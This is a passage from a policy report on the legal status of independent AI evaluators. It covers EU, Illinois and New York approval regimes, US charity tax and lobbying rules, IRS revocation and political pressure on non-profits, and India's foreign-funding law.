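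The amendments also confirm that manufacturers don't need an outside assessment merely because their product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead, they may do so if they also apply standards covering the AI requirements. This will probably reduce demand for notified bodies.

### Evaluating general-purpose models for the Commission

A developer does not need a certificate from a notified body to release a general-purpose AI model, the kind that underlies ChatGPT or Claude. Notified bodies assess systems built for particular high-risk uses. They may assess a medical device that contains a frontier model, but the certificate is for the device, not the model. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce therefore work outside the notified-body system, and designation as notified bodies would not give them the right to examine a new model.

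The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now responsible for the conformity assessment of certain high-risk systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It must delegate this work to notified bodies, which the developer pays directly. If a body does the work inadequately, the Commission may withdraw the delegation with immediate effect, and the provision does not require a hearing first. The body would keep its designation and its other clients.

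Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check a developer's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to carry out these evaluations on its behalf (RGPD, *Article 92*). The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

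The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission selects experts. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission normally selects experts through an open call with published criteria. It can keep a standing list and appoint from it without another competition. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use public procurement.

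An expert appointed this way could have far better access than a voluntary evaluator. The Commission can demand model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. In September 2026, Altman voluntarily promised outside assessors something similar.

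The appointment is less secure than the access. The Commission may end it if:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances puts its independence in serious doubt
- the expert fails to protect confidential information adequately
- the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against evaluators that have just worked inside OpenAI, but it does not automatically disqualify them. The developer under evaluation may submit objections to the expert. The regulation gives the expert no express right to answer those objections and no appeal against dismissal, so the expert would have to rely on its contract or on general EU law. The same regulation gives a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that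 could lead to a fine.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most outside testing of frontier models in Europe will probably take place instead under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they are meeting the Act's duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests.

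The Code treats an evaluator as adequately qualified if it has significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in evaluating models and suitable information security, and has agreed to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides who meets these criteria, and no authority certifies evaluators against them. The AI Office can question the developer's decision when it reviews how the developer follows the Code.

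A developer may skip the external evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception gives small evaluators a practical reason to document their security and experience. An evaluator that a developer considers unqualified cannot appeal.

The 2026 amendments did not strengthen the Code. According to their preamble, codes of practice have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. An evaluator is unlikely to gain a status under the Code that it could show to other clients.

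### Auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, treats paid auditors and academic researchers differently. It applies to platforms and search engines, not AI models themselves, but the 2026 amendments make its risk assessments and audits the first step in examining an AI system embedded in a very large platform or search engine.

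Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each very large online platform to pay for an audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, which must be independent, have proven expertise in risk management and the technical skills for the job, and follow professional standards. Auditors do not apply to an authority for approval. If the Commission thinks an auditor is unfit, it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to obtain a proper audit. The auditor would then probably lose the client without receiving a formal decision against it.

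Researchers who want a platform's internal data under Article 40 do need approval. They apply to a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the final decision belongs to the one in the country where the platform is established. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland. Each researcher must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
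- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the access is necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU or the platform's response to them
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

The coordinator can refuse an applicant who fails any of these conditions. A research organisation must generally be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. METR might qualify. Apollo Research would have more difficulty now that it is a public benefit corporation, unless it put all its profits back into research.

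Approval covers one research project, so a vetted researcher has to apply again for the next one. The platform can also ask the coordinator to amend a data request if it claims that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. An approved researcher may therefore receive less data than planned.

A coordinator must end a researcher's access if it investigates and finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions. It can investigate on its own initiative or on information from others, presumably including the platform. The researcher has a right to respond to the findings before the access ends. Any later appeal depends on national law.

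Researchers who want only data that is already publicly accessible on the platform can ask the platform directly, without being vetted. Staff of non-profits outside universities can use this route too. Applicants must still meet several of the conditions that apply to vetted researchers, but the platform is the first to judge whether they do.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York goes this far, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the bill in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

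The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, describes the auditor as a qualified, independent third party with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

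Shares in the developer clearly count as a financial interest. The audit fee can't count, or no developer could pay an auditor. Free computing and model access, which several evaluators accept, are less clear, and a cautious evaluator would want the question settled before its first audit.

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor. The law appears to create no register of approved auditors and no procedure for disqualifying one, so the state's power over auditors is indirect. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Attorney General who thought an auditor was unqualified or too close to its client could argue that the developer had failed to retain a proper one. Because the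 case would be against the developer, the auditor might have no right to take part, even though its reputation would be at stake.

This arrangement makes entry easy for a small evaluator, which needs no licence and pays no annual fee to the state. It also leaves the evaluator dependent on a few large customers. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and only a handful of companies at the frontier are that large. A developer unhappy with a critical report could hire a different auditor the following year.

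Some auditors who check compliance with Illinois law may also come under California's rules. An audit of compliance with Illinois law alone is not a covered AI audit under those rules, but an auditor that also checks compliance with California law will have to register in California from 2029. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the California, New York and Illinois laws as largely harmonised, so a developer will probably want one audit to cover more than one state.

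### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally contained an audit duty much like the one in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that large developers would have had to hire an independent third party each year, publish a redacted report and submit it to the state's homeland security division.

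Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It dropped the audit requirement, which brought it into line with California's transparency law (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms the omission. Accounts that describe New York as requiring independent audits are based on the earlier text.

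The final act imposes duties on developers, not on auditors or evaluators. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the definition excludes companies that only use or build on other developers' models, including through an online interface. An organisation does not become a developer by testing a model through such an interface.

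The law mentions evaluators only in what it requires developers to report. A large developer's transparency report must describe the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. This could help evaluators a little, because a developer that used none will have to disclose that in its report. However, the public cannot tell from this disclosure whether an evaluator was competent.

Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could perhaps specify what developers must disclose about their evaluators. A rule requiring evaluators to register would be much harder to justify, because the act regulates developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

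### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can use this principle, called pre-emption, to remove state rules on a subject without replacing them.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order of late 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and a lawsuit would succeed only if a court found that the state law breached the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. Losing broadband money might persuade a legislature to repeal a law, but auditors would still have to meet any registration duty until it did.

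An act of Congress could do more, depending on its wording. The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements such as Illinois's audit duty. If the bill passed as written, developers could probably stop commissioning those audits, but no auditor would lose an approval, since Illinois grants none. New York would have no audit duty left to override.

The bill would be harder to apply in California, where AB 1405 binds auditors and SB 813 is voluntary. A broader federal law could expressly end state approval of auditors. Even without such a law, removing the audits that states require would leave registered auditors with less work and make designation less valuable.

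Pre-emption might also replace state approval with something stricter. If Congress adopted the federal licensing in the June 2026 discussion draft, an auditor would deal with one authority instead of several and have much less paperwork. But an auditor that failed to get the federal licence could not move its compliance work to a state more willing to approve it, and a change of administration could affect the whole national market at once. An organisation with political opponents in Washington may therefore be safer under a mixture of state systems, despite the extra paperwork.

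EU approvals would remain in force whatever Congress did.

### The approval systems compared

| Regime | Who must be approved | By whom | Grounds for removal | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | Organisations that carry out mandatory outside assessments of high-risk AI systems | National notifying authority, subject to objections from other states and the Commission | Failure to meet the requirements or perform duties | Right to respond first; then national courts, or EU courts for Commission decisions |
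| EU Article 92 experts | Experts who evaluate general-purpose models for the Commission | European Commission | Serious doubt about independence, poor protection of secrets, or clear proof that the criteria are not met | None in the implementing regulation; contract or general EU law |
| EU Code of Practice | No official approval; evaluators must be adequately qualified | Developer chooses | No formal removal; developer can choose another evaluator | None |
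| Digital Services Act auditors | No official approval; auditors must meet legal conditions | Platform chooses | No formal removal; Commission can act against the platform | None for the auditor |
| Digital Services Act vetted researchers | Researchers seeking a platform's non-public data | National Digital Services Coordinator | Failure to meet the conditions for access | Right to respond first; then national law |
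| Illinois SB 315 | No official approval apparent; auditors must be qualified and independent | Developer chooses | No removal procedure apparent; Attorney General can act against the developer | None apparent for the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody; the final act has no audit duty | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

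## Legal form and tax-exempt status

California's AB 1405 imposes the same basic duties on charities and companies that audit AI developers, but tax and charity law treat them very differently. A US charity can receive tax-deductible donations, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) limits the work it can do for developers. Companies face no such limit on selling audits, though they get no tax relief and have investors to satisfy.

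### The main legal forms

| Form | Who can dissolve or sanction it | What it must disclose | May it sell audits? | What it loses with its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | State attorney general, through a court; IRS for tax | Public annual return (Form 990) with finances and top salaries; large donors' names to the IRS | Yes, within limits; unrelated profits are taxable | Tax exemption, deductible gifts and easy access to foundation grants |
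| 501(c)(4) organisation | State attorney general, through a court; IRS for tax | Form 990, generally without donors' names | Yes, within limits; unrelated profits are taxable | Tax exemption |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders; state courts | Reports to shareholders on its public benefit | Yes | Its public-benefit label and duties; it has no charitable exemption |
| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor | Information for the sponsor's Form 990 | Yes, if the sponsor agrees and within the sponsor's limits | Its legal home and its route to deductible gifts |
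| University centre | The university | Whatever the university must report; public universities also have to follow open-records laws | Yes, through the university; some profits are taxable | Staff, contracts and premises |
| UK charity (England and Wales) | Charity Commission and courts; tax authority for tax relief | Public accounts and annual report | Yes, if the audits further its purposes; otherwise usually through a trading company | Tax relief; its assets must stay in charitable use |
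| Government institute | Ministers or the legislature | Information that freedom-of-information law requires, with exceptions | Only if its mandate allows | Its mandate, budget and staff |

A 501(c)(4) organisation promotes social welfare. It can lobby without a fixed limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts, so the form suits a campaign group better than a laboratory. An evaluator that wanted to campaign for compulsory audits could set one up alongside its charity and keep the two organisations' money separate.

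Fiscal sponsorship lets a new evaluator start work before it has its own tax exemption, because the sponsor employs the staff and receives the grants. But the sponsor's board can close the project, and a tax problem at the sponsor threatens every project it houses. The Treasury plans to change what charities report about these arrangements on Form 990, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* (2026). In May 2026 the plan was at an early stage, and the Treasury had promised to consult on it first.

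In July 2026, the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's legal centre sued to stop the IRS from collecting donor information from non-profits (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). Having foreign donors can create further reporting duties under separate laws.

Public benefit corporations have much lighter supervision than non-profits. In Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, they must report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. But the Federal Trade Commission has clearer authority over companies than over non-profits.

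In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can freeze a charity's bank accounts, remove its trustees and, in serious cases, order it to wind up. The charity can appeal most of these decisions to a tribunal, whereas a government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute could not sue to stop ministers from closing it.

### Apollo Research's change of form

Apollo Research announced its change to a public benefit corporation in January 2026, having said publicly since 2023 that it might do this. It thought that as a non-profit it would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. It also argued that safety research was far behind what the risks required, that catching up would take a much larger organisation, and that AI safety would become a large market.

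A charity cannot simply give its assets to a private company. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take with it, then paid the non-profit that amount. The non-profit's remaining money is to fund its original mission, for example by supporting the science of AI evaluation.

Investors may want an evaluator to stay on good terms with its largest customers. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first seat. The second seat will be added only when the board grows from three seats to six, so for now the other two directors can outvote him.

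As a company, Apollo can sell audits and lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Donors can no longer deduct gifts to it, but it still expects some philanthropic support for its governance and research.

Luthien, an AI safety start-up that is not an evaluator, made a similar change partly to move faster. It had joined a start-up programme that required a for-profit structure, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether its donors could deduct their gifts.

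### Charitable purpose and paid testing

Section 501 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code lists the purposes for which a 501(c)(3) organisation may exist, including science, education, charity and "testing for public safety". An organisation that qualified only under public safety testing would pay no tax on its income, but its donors could not deduct their gifts, because the code's rules on deductible gifts do not cover that purpose. Most AI evaluators would therefore do better to qualify as scientific or educational, even though the public safety category seems ideal for their work.

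The code also forbids a charity to distribute its earnings to insiders such as founders and directors, though it may pay them reasonable salaries. A regulation quoted in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965) requires the charity to serve a public rather than a private interest. This second rule matters more to evaluators because their work also benefits the companies they test. A good evaluation finds faults for the developer and may reassure its customers. A charity can provide such benefits only if they are incidental to its public purpose.

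The nearest precedent concerns drug testing. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS decided that a non-profit did not qualify as a charity because it mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, which needed the results before they could sell the drugs. The non-profit did not qualify even though, according to UC Davis' *Clinical Trial/Drug Test Agreements*, its results were freely available for publication. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978) explains that such testing mainly serves the manufacturers' private interest, and cites the regulation that excludes the ordinary testing or inspection of products from scientific research.

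By analogy, an evaluator can probably keep its charitable status if it chooses its own questions, takes no fee from developers and publishes what it finds. One that mainly sold the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would look much more like the drug tester. Organisations that carry out compulsory audits could therefore find it harder to keep charitable status, even though legislators intend the audits to protect the public.

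Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), scientific research that companies pay for generally counts as serving the public if the researchers publish the results promptly, but not if the sponsor keeps them secret. An evaluator that accepts both a fee and a strict confidentiality agreement for the same project therefore weakens its claim to be doing charitable research.

A charity can do some paid work outside its exempt purpose without losing its exemption, but it pays the 21% corporate tax on the profit. If it charged $1 million for audits unrelated to that purpose and spent $700,000 on them, it would owe about $63,000. If such audits became its main activity, the charity could move them into a taxable subsidiary and receive the profits as dividends.

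Universities have to draw the same distinction. Income from drug testing done merely to meet federal marketing rules is taxable, according to the University of Arizona's *Clinical Trials*. But UC Davis' *Analogous Rulings Regarding Training and Testing Activities* describes a medical college whose income from studies was not taxable. The college designed and managed the studies, its professors and graduate students carried them out, and it used the published results in teaching. A university centre that tests AI models could organise its paid work similarly.

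### Campaigning and lobbying

A 501(c)(3) organisation may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The ban covers published statements and has no minimum threshold, so a single endorsement violates it. An evaluator may publish alarming test results in election week, but it may not add that one candidate would handle the problem better.

Charities may do some lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase the statute does not define. Most public charities can avoid this uncertainty by opting into the spending limit in section 501(h). The limit depends on exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what the charity spends on its mission, including administration but excluding the costs of a separate fundraising unit.

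The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* sets the annual limit at 20% of the first $500,000 of this spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. The first three bands together allow $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000. Above $1.5 million of spending, the formula is:

limit = $225,000 + 5% × (exempt-purpose spending − $1.5 million)

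To reach the $1 million ceiling, a charity needs $775,000 on top of the $225,000. At 5%, that takes a further $15.5 million of spending, so the charity reaches the ceiling when its total spending is $17 million.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Annual lobbying limit | Most it may spend on grass-roots lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |
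| $10 million | $650,000 | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 |

Grass-roots lobbying tries to influence legislation through public opinion, and may use only a quarter of the limit.

A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption only if it normally spends more than 150% of the limit. For example, an evaluator with $10 million of exempt-purpose spending that puts $800,000 into lobbying, none of it grass-roots, is $150,000 over its limit and owes $37,500. Its exemption would be in danger only if it normally spent more than $975,000.

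Congress set the $1 million lobbying ceiling in 1976 and has never raised it. The ceiling could eventually matter to METR, whose lobbying limit would stop growing if its annual spending passed $17 million. METR announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

Much of what evaluators tell governments does not count as lobbying. Non-partisan research is exempt, as is technical advice that a legislative committee or other government body has requested in writing. Comments to an agency on its draft regulations are not lobbying either, because they do not concern legislation. An evaluator could answer a Senate committee's written request for technical advice on an AI bill without using any of its lobbying allowance, but staff time spent writing to the senators unasked to support the bill would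 count towards it.

A charity that loses its status for excessive lobbying or for campaigning cannot become a 501(c)(4) organisation afterwards.

### How the IRS revokes an exemption

Revocation normally requires an examination, with rights of appeal inside the IRS and then in court, as Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) explains. The steps are:

1. The IRS opens an examination. Its staff review the organisation's returns, accounts, contracts and activities, and may interview its managers.
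2. If the examiner concludes that the organisation no longer qualifies, the IRS sends it a proposed revocation with the reasons. The organisation normally has 30 days to object.
3. The IRS's Independent Office of Appeals, which is separate from the examiners, reviews the case and may settle it.
4. If the appeal fails, the IRS issues a final decision. The organisation loses its exemption at this point, and the IRS can backdate the loss to the year in which the violation began.
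5. Under section 7428 of the tax code, the organisation has 90 days to ask a federal court to declare that it still qualifies. It can choose the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, DC, but it must first have used its appeal rights within the IRS.

Donors who gave before the IRS announced the revocation can usually still deduct their gifts, unless they knew it was coming or were partly responsible for it. While a case under section 7428 is pending, the law protects new gifts only up to $1,000 for each individual donor. This protection does little for an evaluator with three or four large donors, though it may help a charity with thousands of small ones.

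Foundations can still make grants to an organisation that has lost its exemption, provided the money goes to charitable purposes. However, they have to supervise the spending more closely and report on it to the IRS. Some would prefer to wait for the outcome of the organisation's case, so an evaluator could lose a year's grants even if it wins.

A charity, even a small one, automatically loses its tax exemption if it fails to file its annual return for three years in a row.

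### Requests for audits by senior officials

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The ban also covers indirect requests and requests to drop an audit. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The penalties include up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to a letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett (2026).

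The ban in section 7217 does not apply to the attorney general or to members of Congress, and an instruction to examine a whole category of organisations may fall outside it. It also allows the treasury secretary to make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy. An official who breaks the law faces punishment, but the violation does not cancel the audit, so the organisation still has to defend itself.

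The IRS's internal manual adds some protection. It does not allow criminal investigators to open a case because of political affiliation, according to a former IRS fraud counsel writing in Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*. But the IRS can change its manual much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

### Suspension under section 501(p)

Section 501(p) suspends an organisation's tax exemption, without the usual revocation process, if the government designates the organisation as terrorist or as a supporter of terrorism. The government can make the designation through immigration law, economic sanctions or an executive order that refers to section 501(p). The suspension begins when the government publishes the designation, and from then on donors cannot deduct their contributions.

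Neither the organisation nor its donors can challenge the designation or the suspension in a tax case, including one under section 7428. The organisation would have to challenge the designation in another kind of case, perhaps by arguing that the president had exceeded his powers or violated the First Amendment. If the government later finds that the designation was wrong, the organisation can recover the tax it overpaid, but not the donations it lost.

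In November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had spent months on an executive order that would use this power against some non-profits. *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that the order might never be signed and that it was unclear which groups it would cover. A White House official called discussion of it speculative. *Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status* (Lee, 2026) reported that the order was still under consideration on 16 November.

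The White House has not used section 501(p) in this way before. Agencies such as the Treasury have already identified nine organisations as having terrorist ties, according to The New Republic's *Trump Plans to Accuse Nonprofits of Having Terrorist Ties*. An earlier bill, described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-331*, would have extended the section to "terrorist supporting organizations" but did not become law.

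Becoming a public benefit corporation would not protect an evaluator from the worst outcome, an asset freeze. If the government designated the evaluator under economic sanctions, it could freeze the evaluator's assets whether the evaluator was a company or a charity.

### State attorneys general

Even if a charity satisfies the IRS, state attorneys general can generally demand its records, sue to remove its directors or recover misspent money, and ask a court to dissolve it. They may also review a transfer of charitable assets to a company, which gives them influence over an evaluator that wants to change its legal form. The attorney general of the state where a charity is incorporated usually has the strongest powers, but others can act if the charity raises money in their states.

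Dissolution is hard to obtain. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, over alleged misspending. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022 but let other claims continue, and a jury later found the association liable. Even an organisation that avoids dissolution can face years of litigation.

An attorney general could also accuse an evaluator of misleading the public if it raised money from donors by claiming that developers gave it no help, while accepting free computing from those developers. METR avoids this problem by disclosing the free access it receives.

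State governors may also be able to restrict nonprofits. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, had to stop operating in Florida in November 2026 after the governor designated it under a state terrorism measure, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as 'Terrorist' Groups*.

### Federal pressure on non-profits in 2025 and 2026

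President Trump signed a national security memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence on 25 September 2025, about two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It directed the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation was directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism. The memorandum associated domestic terrorism with views such as "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity", and critics feared that the IRS would target organisations for their opinions.

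The Treasury began working with the FBI in October 2025 to find out who was funding antifa, a loose left-wing movement that Trump has designated a domestic terrorist organisation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the investigation had made "substantial progress", according to The Washington Times (2026). The IRS has confirmed that its criminal investigators are working with the FBI to investigate people and organisations that may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence.

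A letter from Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), cites a *New York Post* report of 27 August 2026 that Treasury officials were preparing a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of left-leaning organisations. According to the letter, the newspaper named CAIR, the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, among others, and reported that officials wanted to finish much of the work before the November elections. The senators asked for the blueprint and for details of any contact between political officials and the IRS about particular taxpayers.

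In April, House Democrats sent the IRS a letter with 16 questions. More than four months later, the IRS had answered none of them, according to Doggett and Sewell (2026), two of the letter's signatories. They also quoted Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute, who objected to revoking tax exemptions along ideological lines. In September, Doggett and Sewell introduced the PROOF Act, which would write into law procedural protections for non-profits under IRS examination.

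The administration says it is acting against violence and the abuse of charitable status. Bessent argued in May that grant-makers should know whom they fund and bear responsibility if a recipient is violent or suppresses people's rights. In July he said the Treasury was looking for charities that had become channels for foreign influence. Republicans in Congress have defended the proposed changes to Form 990 as overdue transparency for a large and lightly supervised sector. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, testified that the president's statements about his opponents had "no influence" on the agency.

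The IRS can lawfully revoke the tax exemption of a charity that funds violence, so much of the dispute is about how officials choose their targets. Public evidence on that point is limited because the August report relied partly on unnamed officials and the IRS has not released its criteria. The senators' letter cites no completed revocation under the reported plan.

In *Inside Job*, a paper giving his personal views, Joshua Mintz, the general counsel of the MacArthur Foundation, identifies two legal grounds that the IRS might use to revoke a charity's tax exemption: pursuing illegal purposes and violating a fundamental public policy (Mintz, 2026). The Supreme Court accepted the second ground in 1983, when it upheld the loss of Bob Jones University's exemption over its ban on interracial dating and marriage.

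The government has proposed rules that apply similar reasoning to diversity programmes. They would deny exemption to private schools with race-based policies, including policies meant to promote diversity (Shaw, 2026, *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules*). These rules would not apply to AI evaluators. The illegality ground could in theory apply to an evaluator whose tests broke computer misuse law, but one accident during a security test would be weak evidence of an illegal purpose.

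None of the organisations named in these letters and reports is an AI evaluator, and no tax action against METR has been reported. But in September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding depended on donors with shares in Anthropic and called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it.

Evaluators could still lose money if their funders came under investigation. Mintz suggests that a foundation worried about government action might consider making only grants closely linked to its mission. An evaluator whose largest donor works mainly on immigration or civil rights might then lose its grant, even if nobody in government had objected to its AI work.

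## Registration rules for foreign funding

Foreign-funding laws determine whether an organisation may accept money from abroad and what it must disclose about that money. They affect funding more directly than an investigation into a donor, which can also lead to an evaluator losing a grant. The laws rarely mention research or testing, so an organisation may be allowed to do its work but still have to close because it can't pay its staff.

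### How a funding rule closes an organisation

Under the strictest laws, an organisation must register before it can receive foreign money, then report what it receives and how it spends it. Some countries also require it to label everything it publishes with a term such as "foreign agent", which can drive away partners and domestic donors. The authority can refuse registration, or cancel it later for a reporting error or for spending outside the approved purposes. After a cancellation, the organisation can't accept new foreign gifts, and its bank may block the foreign money it already holds, so it can lose staff it is unable to pay.

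How long an organisation lasts without foreign funding depends on its domestic income and reserves. Suppose an evaluator spends $500,000 a month, gets three-quarters of its income from abroad and has $1.5 million in the bank. Without the foreign income it is $375,000 short each month, so its reserves last four months. If $1 million of the reserves also came from abroad and the bank freezes it, the remaining $500,000 lasts about six weeks, which is less time than most court cases take.

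### India's Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR) in New Delhi is a policy institute, not an AI evaluator. It is a non-profit founded in 1973, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) allows non-profits to accept foreign donations only if they have registered with the Ministry of Home Affairs or obtained its prior permission.

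Tax officials inspected CPR on 7 September 2022 (The Wire, *FCRA Should Be an Instrument of Financial Accountability Not of Security*). According to The Hindu, the ministry suspended CPR's FCRA registration for 180 days on 27 February 2023 and later extended the suspension. The ministry said CPR had used foreign funds outside the objects of its trust. The suspension froze more than 220 million rupees, then about $2.7 million (Newslaundry, *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s FCRA registration*, 2024).

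The tax authority then retrospectively cancelled CPR's tax exemption on 30 June 2023. The Delhi High Court put that order on hold, and the Supreme Court dismissed the tax department's petition against the High Court's decision, according to a summary of *PCIT v. Centre for Policy Research*. This gave CPR temporary relief on tax but did not unfreeze its foreign money.

CPR had 106 research and programme staff in 2021–22, according to Newslaundry's *Layoffs, pay cuts* (2023). In 2023, when it asked the Delhi High Court to release 25% of its funds, CPR said that it had not paid salaries since March, that 83 employees had left and that its work had come to a halt (Scroll's *CPR says its operations have come to a 'grinding halt'*). Domestic donations also fell because Indian donors were "developing cold feet", a CPR fellow told Newslaundry. Newslaundry (2024) reported that CPR had cut its staff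 by 75% by March 2024, when its president, Yamini Aiyar, was preparing to step down.

CPR received the final cancellation on 10 January 2024. One of the ministry's reasons was that CPR had published reports on "current affairs programmes", which the FCRA does not allow recipients of foreign money to produce. Centre for Policy Research (2024) replied that the ministry had mistaken policy reports on CPR's website for current affairs programming, and called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate". According to Madhyamam's *Govt cancels think tank Centre for Policy Research's FCRA licence*, an unnamed official said another reason was that CPR's activities were likely to affect the state's economic interest. The allegations against CPR included using foreign money for protests and for lawsuits against coal mines.

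The current affairs reason should worry evaluators most. Much of their work is publishing reports on the dangers of newly released AI models, and these reports are at least as topical as a think tank's policy paper.

CPR survived the FCRA action, but as a much smaller institute. In its annual report overview, it described reduced funding and operations and "continuing legal processes", though it had kept its research projects going (Centre for Policy Research, 2026).

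### Later Indian rulings and the 2026 Bill

By March 2026, nearly 20,000 organisations in India had lost their licences under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 12 years, according to The Indian Express' *Democracy needs civic action. New FCRA rules shrink it*. About 16,000 are still registered. Since 2020, the Act has barred them from passing foreign money to partner organisations and from spending more than 20% of it on administration. An evaluator in India could therefore not share foreign grants with university teams.

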